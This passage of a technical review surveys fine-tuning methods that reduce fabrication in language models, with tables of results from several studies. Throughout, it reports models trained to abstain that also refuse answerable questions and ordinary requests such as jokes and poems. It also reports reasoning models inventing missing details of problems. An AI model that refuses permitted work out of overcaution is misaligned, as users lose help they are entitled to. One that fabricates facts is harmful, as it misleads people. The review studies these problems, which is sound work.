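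The procedure cost $44 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per answer. At that rate, a million answers would cost about $13,000, plus the computing time for the base model's replies. Developers would have to repeat the work for every new base model. Becker and colleagues regard the method as a precise research tool that is not yet suited to preparing data on a large scale. They also expect it to be harder to write questions for answers that combine many facts with reasoning.

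### The methods compared on one model

Becker and colleagues used the same training settings to fine-tune Qwen 3 4B on each version of the Open Assistant data, then asked each model for 500 biographies. The share of supported claims excludes refusals and claims that the fact-checker could neither confirm nor refute. The number of false claims is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Training answers | Claims supported | Number supported | Number false (approx.) | Refusals |
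|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 9,800 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 45.1% | 5,043 | 6,100 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 5,000 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 |

The order was the same on WildHalu but the gaps were smaller, with 73.0% for FLAME, 76.6% for the original answers, 81.2% for UNIT-cut and 84.2% for Recall Rewrite.

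Recall Rewrite produced about half as many true statements as ordinary SFT and less than a quarter as many false ones. Its 56.2% accuracy covers only the people it described. On the 248 people both models described, the ordinarily trained model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims (49% true), while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 and 8.0 (56% true). Only about eight points of the 20-point gain in the table therefore come from more accurate biographies of the same people, and the rest comes from skipping people about whom the ordinary model was mostly wrong.

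Those refusals were well placed. Of the 252 people whom Recall Rewrite declined to describe, the ordinary model described 248, and for 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. Recall Rewrite made more unnecessary refusals on WildHalu. Eight of its 55 refusals there concerned things that the ordinary model described mostly correctly, including the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of its claims were true.

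Becker and colleagues also report a FActScore that counts every refusal as fully supported. On this measure, Recall Rewrite scored 76.4% on biographies, compared with 34.1% for ordinary SFT, but refusals account for 50 of the 76 points. UNIT-cut is a better choice for a developer who wants an answer to every question, because it produces as many true claims as ordinary SFT, a third fewer false ones and hardly any refusals.

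A larger set of ordinary training answers did not help. After Qwen 3 4B was trained on the SFT data of Tülu 3, which is hundreds of times larger, 34.4% of its biographical claims were supported. Recall Rewrite also worked on a second model, OLMo 3 7B, where it raised the share of supported claims from 37.3% to 47.3% and the number of refusals from 3 to 120.

### Why FLAME helped one model and not another

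FLAME raised accuracy on biographies by almost five points in Lin and colleagues' experiment but lowered it by two in Becker and colleagues'. The most obvious difference is the size of the base model, which had 70 billion parameters in the first experiment and 4 billion in the second. A small model has learned less about most people, so its own answers contain more fabrications, which training on those answers can reinforce. Lin and colleagues' 7B pilot fits this explanation, since fine-tuning the model on biographies it had written made it slightly less accurate.

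Evidence Rewrite provides a partial test, because it also begins with the base model's own answers. Removing the unsupported claims and skipping the expansion step gave 37.8% on biographies, nearly four points above FLAME. Becker and colleagues' version of FLAME also differed from Lin and colleagues' in using one answer per factual prompt instead of ten and a different model to sort the prompts. Neither group varied the model's size while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed, so the explanation remains unproven.

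### Changing only the share of known claims

The comparison of methods cannot show that unknown claims cause the fabrication, because the training sets also differ in length, wording and number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore built three sets from the Recall Rewrite data. All three had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals each, but the factual claims in the answers were all known, half known or all unknown.

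| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |

Training only on known claims clearly gave the best result. Becker and colleagues held every factor constant except answer length. Unknown claims were rarer than known ones, so the training sets that needed them had shorter answers. This difference in length probably doesn't explain the result, since the model trained on the longest answers made the smallest share of false claims.

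Refusals changed even more than accuracy. All three models had seen the same number of refusals in training, but on biographies the first model refused 214 times and the last refused 4 times. Examples of refusal seem to work only if the other training answers don't show the model answering beyond its knowledge. Kang and colleagues similarly found that the placement of "I don't know" answers mattered more than their number.

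The near-equal results at 50% and 0% known claims are harder to explain. If every unknown claim added to the damage, the model trained only on unknown claims should have done clearly worse. Perhaps a moderate share of unknown claims is enough to teach a model to guess. Dang and colleagues found nearly the reverse using invented people: accuracy fell sharply only once most facts of one kind were unknown. Becker and colleagues did not test shares of known claims between 50% and 100%, the range where ordinary training data lies.

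Another comparison suggests that the share of known claims in the training data is not the only thing that affects accuracy. About 79% of the factual claims in the original human answers were known to Qwen, yet after training on those answers, 36.0% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported. The model trained only on unknown claims did slightly better, at 39.1%. Its training data had shorter answers and 302 refusals, and either could have offset the effect of the unknown claims.

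The number of refusals in the training data also matters a good deal. When Becker and colleagues reduced it from 302 to 100 and kept the same filter, Recall Rewrite refused 66 biographies, and its share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, just below UNIT-cut. They then kept the 100 refusals but used a stricter filter, which required at least three questions to receive two supporting replies each. The share rose to 49.8%, with 65 refusals and slightly more true claims. Since the model refused about as often with either filter, this is good evidence that filtering claims itself contributes to the higher share. On WildHalu, however, the stricter filter brought no improvement.

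### More refusals, including unwanted ones

UnknownBench tests whether a model refuses the right questions. Half of its questions are unanswerable because they rest on a false premise, ask about an invented concept or contain a made-up noun in place of a real one. As in AbstentionBench, recall is the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that are correct. The last column is calculated from these two figures. Each cell gives ordinary SFT first and Recall Rewrite second.

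| Unanswerable questions | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% → 64.1% | 83.1% → 74.0% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% → 66.3% | 79.0% → 71.4% | 12% → 27% |
| Made-up nouns | 50.7% → 79.1% | 67.7% → 62.6% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite helped the model identify more of the unanswerable questions but roughly doubled its refusals of answerable ones. Some of those refusals may have been appropriate, because a 4-billion-parameter model may not know the answer to an answerable question. Becker and colleagues emphasise the F1 score of precision and recall, which rose in all three groups of questions. The gains were more modest in the share of questions handled correctly, which rose by about four points for invented concepts and three for made-up nouns, and fell by two for false premises.

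General ability changed little, with the average over four benchmarks going from 69.8% with ordinary SFT to 68.9% with Recall Rewrite. Scores rose slightly on programming and on a test of common misconceptions, but fell from 83.6% to 81.3% on school mathematics and from 57.5% to 54.3% on following precise instructions. The mathematics errors were all ordinary mistakes rather than refusals. Refusals caused the entire drop in instruction following, where the model declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing that need little factual knowledge. It learned this from its training data, where the rewriting step had produced refusals for prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!"

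### Teaching the missing facts first

A developer can also close the gap from the other side, by teaching the model the facts before it trains on answers that need them. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, do this with two sets of LoRA weights, one for knowledge and one for the task. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, the first stage trains the knowledge weights on statements of the facts:

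$$
\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\; D_{\text{know}})
$$

For a biography of John Estes, the set *D*_know would contain separate statements of his birth year, birthplace and so on, each in several wordings. The second stage freezes the knowledge weights and trains the task weights on the biographies themselves:

$$
\min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\; D_{\text{task}})
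$$

By this stage the model can recall when Estes was born, so training can teach it to write down what it recalls instead of guessing. After training, Liu and colleagues discard the knowledge weights and use θ₀ + Δ_skill.

The task weights must then work with a store of knowledge they never trained with by itself. To make them depend on whatever the model knows, Liu and colleagues invent people and create several sets of facts about them. One set might contain only the birth year of an invented Avery Linwood, and another only her birthplace. The prompt always asks for her biography, but the correct answer changes with the knowledge weights in use, so memorising one answer won't work for every set. Real people would not work because the base model might know the facts that a given set leaves out.

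Discarding the knowledge weights should also limit the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe, because it removes the changes that stored the new facts. But Liu and colleagues did not design the method for that purpose, and the task weights could still affect old facts.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on biographies, descriptions of medical topics and short questions, and report better factual accuracy than existing methods on both long and short answers. In preliminary experiments, a model trained only on biographies of invented people could still write about real ones. This approach would spare developers from estimating what the model knows, but they would need to generate the facts and train extra weights. The experiments cover narrow tasks with answers built around listed facts. General instruction data, such as the Open Assistant prompts, would be harder to prepare this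 way because an answer may depend on knowledge it doesn't state.

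## Can a model be trained to say that it does not know?

Developers can also keep the training questions that a model can't answer and change their answers to "I don't know". Kang et al. and Gekhman et al. both did this without changing the cross-entropy loss, and their models gave fewer wrong answers. Two papers from late 2023 had already described a full procedure for relabelling answers this way. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which questions should get the new answer.

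### Choosing which questions get "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) first has the base model answer every training question once. Questions it answers correctly go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. One version then replaces the answers to the uncertain questions with phrases such as "It is not known." In the main version, every question keeps its correct answer, followed by "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and the reply "I am sure" for certain questions or "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. The model then trains on this data for one epoch with the ordinary loss.

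The main version discards no correct answers and produces a confidence for every reply. But it also trains the model on facts it doesn't know, though training for only one epoch should limit the harm. Checking one answer per question is also a crude test of knowledge. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing will guess correctly a quarter of the time, which puts the question in the certain set.

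Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting the questions without using the correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and its uncertainty is the entropy of those answers:

$$
u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j
$$

Here *p*_j is the share of the ten answers that give answer *j*. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the reply "I am unsure". For LLaMA 13B, this method worked slightly better on short factual questions than checking answers did, and slightly worse on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Its weakness is that it counts a model as certain even if the model always gives the same wrong answer.

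*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 13B, which was already an assistant, on 8,000 trivia questions. The researchers sampled ten answers per question from the model and compared them with the correct answer. Their basic method treats a question as known if at least one of the ten is right. It trains the model to answer known questions with one of its own correct answers, and unknown questions with an apology for not being able to answer. A second method, Multisample, makes each of the ten answers a separate training example and replaces the wrong ones with an abstention.

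If the model gets a question right three times in ten, the basic method trains it to answer, while Multisample gives it three examples with the answer and seven with an abstention. As with the birth months, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares, so the model should learn to abstain with a probability of about 0.7. If it always gives its most probable reply, it will abstain. Multisample therefore raises the threshold for answering from one correct answer in ten to roughly one in two.

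A third method adds a confidence statement to the answers, such as "I'm about 90% confident". *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) makes confidence the target. The model states its confidence before answering, and the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

### Counting over-refusal

An invented example shows how this training can go wrong. Its last two questions come from test sets that Zhang and colleagues used. No animal called a Leogoteo exists, and mice do not catch cats.

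| Question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In which country is Timbuktu? | Mali (right) | Mali (right) |
| What is the capital of Mongolia? | Ulaanbaatar (right) | Ulaanbaatar (right) |
| Which metal has the symbol Fe? | Iron (right) | Iron (right) |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot (right) | I don't know |
| Which river flows through Cork? | The Shannon (wrong) | The Shannon (wrong) |
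| When did the composer Lili Boulanger die? | 1920 (wrong) | I don't know |
| How long does a Leogoteo live in the wild? | About 12 years (wrong) | I don't know |
| Why can mice catch cats? | They are quicker (wrong) | I don't know |

Yang and colleagues compare each reply with what the model said before training. Over-conservativeness is the share of previously correct answers that have become abstentions, here one in four, because of *Middlemarch*. Prudence covers the questions that the model failed before and still doesn't answer correctly. It is the share of these on which the model now abstains, here three in four. The honesty score combines the two:

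$$
\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-conservativeness}\big)
$$

The model in the example scores 75%. A model that always answers and a model that always abstains both score 50%.

AbstentionBench scores the same replies differently because it credits abstention only when a question has no answer, regardless of what the model knows. The model abstained on both unanswerable questions, so its abstention recall is 100%. But only two of its four abstentions were on those questions, so its precision is 50%. The abstention on Lili Boulanger lowers its precision, even though the model could not have given the correct date.

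On new trivia questions, Yang and colleagues measured the following for Llama 2 Chat 13B. Accuracy includes correct answers that the model hedged.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Basic method | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
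| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

All the training methods scored higher than the prompt on prudence and accuracy. Multisample abstained most, both on questions the model could answer and on those it couldn't. Stating confidence in words looks like the better compromise, since it kept accuracy almost unchanged. On requests other than factual questions, such as summaries and creative writing, GPT-4 rated the Multisample model's answers only slightly lower than the original model's (8.56 versus 8.62 out of 10).

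R-Tuning had a much larger downside. The table below shows the results for 100 short factual questions from the ParaRel dataset when training replaced uncertain answers with expressions of ignorance. The figures are rounded and calculated from the accuracy and answer rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Model and test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning: right / wrong | R-Tuning: right / wrong / declined |
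|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, short facts, subjects seen in training | 67 / 33 | 38 / 6 / 56 |
| LLaMA 13B, short facts, new subjects | 42 / 58 | 23 / 7 / 70 |
| LLaMA 13B, MMLU, subjects seen in training | 43 / 57 | 24 / 18 / 57 |
| LLaMA 7B, MMLU, subjects seen in training | 33 / 67 | 4 / 5 / 90 |

On short facts, R-Tuning removed more than 80% of the wrong answers but also over 40% of the right ones. After this training, LLaMA 7B answered very few MMLU questions and got fewer than half of those right. Some of the correct answers it no longer gave would have been lucky guesses, since random guessing gets a quarter of these questions right.

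This reluctance matters when interpreting R-Tuning's most striking result. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the same version of LLaMA 7B refused to answer 98% to 99.5%, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. The tests could not show whether the model would also refuse answerable questions, because they contained none. Zhang and colleagues left out the 2,337 answerable questions in SelfAware, one of the three sets.

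### Training on things that do not exist

R-Tuning and Alignment for Honesty have to sort the training questions again for every model. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) avoid this by asking about invented terms, which no model can know. They searched for 909 such terms on Google, Bing and Brave and in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and kept the 676 that they found in none of these sources.

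In the HypoTermInstruct dataset, each question about an invented term also mentions a real one. A good answer explains the real term and states that the other does not exist. For example, if the question mentions "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", the answer should state that the model doesn't recognise the term. The dataset also contains questions about real terms only. The answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, and a check removed any that left out a term, treated an invented term as real or treated a real term as invented. This left 31,487 answers to 11,151 questions on 20 topics.

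To measure the effect, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel used LoRA to fine-tune the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They drew 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and number of epochs, and trained each version twice with every combination. One run used 68,856 examples from seven general instruction datasets. The other used the same number of examples but replaced about 13% of them with HypoTermInstruct questions, each with one answer. This produced 400 pairs of runs, and the figures below are median differences within pairs, in percentage points.

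| Test | Llama base | Llama assistant | Gemma base | Gemma assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented terms | +0.19 | +1.15 | +24.95 | +25.91 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | +0.39 | +0.86 | +0.69 | +0.61 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Following instructions | −0.28 | −0.46 | 0.00 | +0.55 |
| Safety | −1.87 | −0.58 | −2.29 | −0.46 |

The test questions covered technology and social media, two topics absent from the training data. Gemma still improved by about 25 points, so it did more than memorise the invented terms it was trained on. But FActScore, which measures accuracy in biographies, rose by less than a point in every case. Biographies are a better guide to everyday fabrication because they concern real people about whom the model knows some facts but not others. Gemma seems to have learned mainly to recognise invented terms. Llama barely learned even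 that, and the reason is unclear.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel see signs of a more general skill. In one example, the control model and the model trained on HypoTermInstruct each wrote a biography of the singer Liam Payne, and both wrongly called him an actor. The control model went on to invent an acting career, but the other model stopped writing. They chose this example from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score, so it is weak evidence of how the models typically behave.

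The side effects were also small, except on safety. The base models' safety scores fell by about two points, perhaps because the new examples contained no refusals of harmful requests. The assistant versions' scores fell by less, and those drops were not statistically significant. Explicit refusals of questions about real terms rose by only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and answers that ignored the terms fell by more, so the share of substantive answers rose. The full answers about real terms in the training data may have helped, though this test used the same kind of question as the training.

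### Its own limits, or the look of an unanswerable question?

A model can learn to abstain without learning anything about its own knowledge. If most of the "I don't know" answers in its training data follow questions about obscure people, it can learn to decline questions about obscure people.

Tests on new questions provide some evidence that models learn more than this. After Multisample training on trivia, Yang and colleagues' model declined 86% of questions about scientific papers from 2023, which it could not have known, and 9% of questions it almost certainly could answer. These two sets of questions look very different, so the model might have told them apart by wording alone. A dataset of real search queries is a harder test because it mixes known and unknown questions. On that dataset, prudence was 65% and over-conservativeness 24%, meaning the model was much more likely to decline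 questions it had failed before, but also declined about a quarter of those it had answered correctly.

Labels computed for one model also partly apply to another. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the questions they had sorted into certain and uncertain for three LLaMA-type models. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the uncertain questions. The labels therefore reflect general difficulty as well as what a particular model doesn't know, and a model trained on them could learn to spot difficult questions.

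The clearest test would be to train a model on labels computed for a different model. Wee and Baghdadi came close with their 7B and 13B models, but their training sets also differed in the number of abstentions. Kang and colleagues' comparison with randomly placed abstentions is better evidence that a model can learn to use some signal of its own familiarity with a question, although the general difficulty of the questions might also explain part of the result.

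Even a model that can tell which facts it lacks may miss other reasons to abstain. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and its owner asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner doesn't mention and medical knowledge can't supply.

AbstentionBench shows that training can improve abstention on some kinds of question and worsen it on others. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1, after each stage of its training. SFT and preference training raised abstention recall on most kinds of question, but SFT sharply lowered it on questions that lacked necessary details. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention more broadly. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the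 assistants they were built from, and they often invented the missing details of mathematics problems. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. A prompt that listed the situations calling for abstention improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models.

### Signals that arrive too late

If the doubt is already inside the model, training may need to make the model act on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the decision to answer or abstain in ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions: questions with no known answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing. Each set also contained answerable questions.

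They measured the model's preference just before it writes its first token. Let *A* be the set of tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know", and *C* the set of all other tokens. With *z* for a token's raw score, the margin is

$$
\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)
$$

A positive margin means that the leading answer token is more probable than the leading abstention token. For one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25, which makes the answer token about 26 times as probable. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

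The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions had answers. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. Over-refusal was about as common, with a negative margin for 32% of the answerable questions in the held-out test.

To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and feed-forward layer an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing all gates open and then while pushing them shut. The parts that mattered, typically about 5% of the total, were those whose gates resisted the push. Parts that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention were concentrated in later layers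 and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that had already built up.

This division is somewhat oversimplified. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts that supposedly promote answering, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse. They explain that these parts also help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Strengthening the abstention parts up to threefold had the expected effect, but it mostly replaced one error with another. The share of unanswerable questions with a positive margin fell from 30% to 20%, while the share of answerable questions with a negative margin rose from 32% to 42%.

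A small separate classifier, which uses the contributions of these parts to decide whether the model should answer, did better. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut over-refusal from 32% to 13%. A competing method that uses the network's activations without first locating the circuit reached 79%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the details of the circuit. The classifier also beat the models' own decisions on two unfamiliar datasets, by about 7 points on average. However, Nguyen and colleagues trained it on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable and did not test it on answerable questions that a model gets wrong.

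## Can a different loss function reduce fabrication?

Relabelling or rewriting the training answers leaves the cross-entropy loss function unchanged, and self-distillation only adds a penalty to it. Researchers have also changed how the loss treats individual tokens. Some versions give less weight to improbable tokens, leave out doubtful claims, or lower the probability of known fabrications. Others reserve some probability for abstaining, or train the network's internal activations rather than its output words.

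### Pushing less on improbable tokens

An early method, loss truncation, drops the training examples with the highest loss. Many of these are flawed, such as summaries containing facts that their sources lack. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) reports a score of 23.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 22.8 for the two baselines. It adds that such scores can't capture the full benefit, because a model scores higher by imitating its training data, including the hallucinated parts.

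Dropping whole examples is wasteful, since one surprising name can remove an otherwise useful answer. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, change the weight of each token instead. They study a family of losses for a target token with probability *p*:

$$
f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{upward push on the target's score} = p^{\alpha}(1-p)
$$

As α approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy, whose push is 1 − *p*. When α is 1, the loss is 1 − *p* and the push is *p*(1 − *p*). Li and colleagues also tested ordinary cross-entropy with a cutoff that skips tokens with a probability below 0.2.

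| Probability of the target token | Push under cross-entropy | Push under 1 − *p* | Push with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The 1 − *p* loss pushes on a very improbable token about a fiftieth as strongly as cross-entropy does, but almost as strongly on a probable one.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned several models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests.

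| Base model | Before training | Cross-entropy | With the cutoff | 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

The cutoff did about as well as the 1 − *p* loss, so most of the gain came from ignoring improbable tokens. But ignoring them helps only when a model already knows the field well. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B gave the tokens of the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.76 and 0.81. On medical reasoning, where the average was about 0.50, the 1 − *p* loss and cross-entropy performed about equally. On puzzles with words drawn in keyboard characters, the average was about 0.01 and cross-entropy did better, because nearly everything the model had to learn was improbable.

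In theory, the 1 − *p* loss could reduce fabrication. The tokens that carry unfamiliar facts usually have low probabilities, so the model would barely learn them, much as with early stopping. However, the first token of "I don't know" may also be improbable, in which case the loss would make abstention hard to teach.

The loss also favours overconfident guesses. In the earlier example with unfamiliar people's birth months, let *q*ᵢ be the share of people born in month *i* and *p*ᵢ the model's probability for that month. The average loss is then

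$$
1 - \sum_i q_i p_i
$$

The average 1 − *p* loss is lowest when the most common month gets all the probability. If 10% of the people were born in July and fewer in every other month, a model that minimized cross-entropy would give July 10%, while one that minimized 1 − *p* would give it 100%. The small gradient on improbable tokens might keep a model from getting that far, but the 1 − *p* loss does not reward spreading probability across months.

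Nobody seems to have measured fabrication under this loss. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with cross-entropy for teaching models to reason at length, and found that it did better on simple reasoning but worse on complex reasoning. The paper also found that models trained only on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of models trained on correct reasoning. Mistakes in training text may therefore do little harm when the model is learning a method rather than facts. But Yu and colleagues graded only the final results, so the models could have learned to invent intermediate steps without affecting the scores.

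### Skipping or softening doubtful claims

A low probability is only an indirect sign of a doubtful fact. If developers know which claims are doubtful, the loss can treat them separately. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, give each sentence of a training answer a risk score from 0 to 1, which is higher the less support its facts have. A sentence that relies on a riskier earlier one takes on the earlier one's score. Within these sentences they mark the tokens that state facts, such as names and numbers, and add a term to the loss for those tokens:

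$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\big[-\log(1-p_t)\big]
$$

Here *p*_t is the probability of the target token, and *N*_fact is the number of tokens that state facts. The weight α_t equals the risk score when the penalty applies and 0 otherwise. The extra term grows as the model assigns a higher probability to a risky token, so it counteracts the cross-entropy term.

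The penalty applies only if the target is the model's most probable token and would remain so after its probability is multiplied by 1 minus the risk. For example, the model might give the target "1912" a probability of 0.80 as the year of a battle, and the nearest rival 0.10. With a risk of 0.2, the target falls to 0.64 and the rival rises to 0.18, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.6, the target falls to 0.32 and the rival rises to 0.34, so it doesn't. This rule keeps training from promoting a different and possibly false year, but it also exempts many of the riskiest claims, including, by the formula, any claim with a risk of 1.

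Where the penalty does apply, it mainly limits confidence. Cross-entropy pushes the target up by 1 − *p*, and the penalty pushes it down by λα*p*. With Xu and colleagues' preferred λ of 0.1 and a risk α of 0.2, the two balance at a probability *p* of about 0.98 if both terms are averaged over the same number of tokens. PRISM averages the penalty over fewer tokens, so the actual limit is somewhat lower.

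Xu and colleagues trained three base models on user requests paired with answers written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Their factual score averages results from two question-answering tests and an automatic check of whether an answer agrees with a supplied text.

| Base model | Ordinary SFT | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 72.9 |

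These gains provide little evidence about fabrication from memory, because both question-answering tests supplied five retrieved passages with each question. The smallest gain may also be noise. On Qwen3 4B, the score for following instructions was 53.4% with λ at 0.01, 63.4% at 0.1 and 51.8% at 0.5. This erratic pattern suggests that individual runs vary a good deal by chance.

When Xu and colleagues removed the extra penalty but still masked doubtful facts, Qwen3 4B's factual score was 73.8, slightly lower than with ordinary SFT. One possible reason is that masking a fact doesn't mask the words leading up to it. If the loss skips only the year in "The battle took place in 1912", the model still learns to write "The battle took place in" and then has to supply a year. Recall Rewrite avoids this by removing the whole claim.

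Masking has a clearer purpose when training text contains deliberate mistakes. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) train models to check their own answers before replying. A model answers a question, answers a related question as a check, and then answers the original again with the check in its context. If its first and last answers disagree, it abstains. The training data must include wrong answers to provide examples of disagreement, but ordinary SFT would also teach the model to produce those wrong answers.

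Their remedy is to leave the wrong answers in the text but skip them in the loss. If an example consists of stages *s*₁ to *s*_K, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j:\,s_j \text{ is not a wrong answer}}\;\sum_{t \in s_j}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})
$$

A stricter version also skips everything before the last wrong answer. An invented example shows which stages count towards the loss when the question is which river flows through Cork (the Lee).

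| Stage | Text | No masking | Wrong answers masked | Stricter masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | The Shannon | Counts | Skipped | Skipped |
| Check question | On which river's islands did the centre of Cork grow up? | Counts | Counts | Skipped |
| Answer to the check | The Blackwater | Counts | Skipped | Skipped |
| Second answer | The Blackwater | Counts | Skipped | Skipped |
| Comparison | The answers disagree | Counts | Counts | Counts |
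| Reply to the user | I don't know | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Altinisik and colleagues trained eight assistants with 2 to 12 billion parameters on trivia questions. The table gives results for two of these assistants per 100 new trivia questions. An abstention is needless if the original model answered the question correctly.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
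| Gemma 2 9B, original | 77.0 | 22.0 | – |
| Trained to abstain where it was wrong before | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Self-checking, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Self-checking, wrong answers masked | 74.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 79.9 | 14.8 | – |
| Trained to abstain where it was wrong before | 70.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| Self-checking, no masking | 73.8 | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| Self-checking, wrong answers masked | 75.0 | 10.1 | 6.1 |

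Self-checking clearly kept more correct answers than plain training to abstain. Masking is harder to judge. Altinisik and colleagues introduced it to stop the model from learning false answers, but it increased wrong answers in five of the eight models. It more consistently reduced needless abstentions. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, masking wrong answers raised the scores of all eight models, by 0.7 to 4.3 points per 100 questions.

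The trained models also did better on three other sets of short questions, but many errors remained. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, Gemma 2 9B correctly answered 56% of those it attempted, up from 44%.

Another experiment bears on whether models learn their own limits or just recognise hard questions. Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma models on examples produced by Qwen models, and vice versa. These models abstained on 0.3% to 4.1% of questions, compared with 16% to 36% after training on their own examples with wrong answers masked. If general difficulty were enough to guide abstention, another model's examples should have worked better. The near absence of abstentions makes sense if the borrowed labels were effectively random for the model being trained. It would then give abstention the same modest probability on every question, and an answer would always be more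 probable. Against this interpretation, Gemma 2 2B also abstained on only 4.3% of questions when it was trained on examples from a larger Gemma 2 model.

### Pushing down names that do not exist

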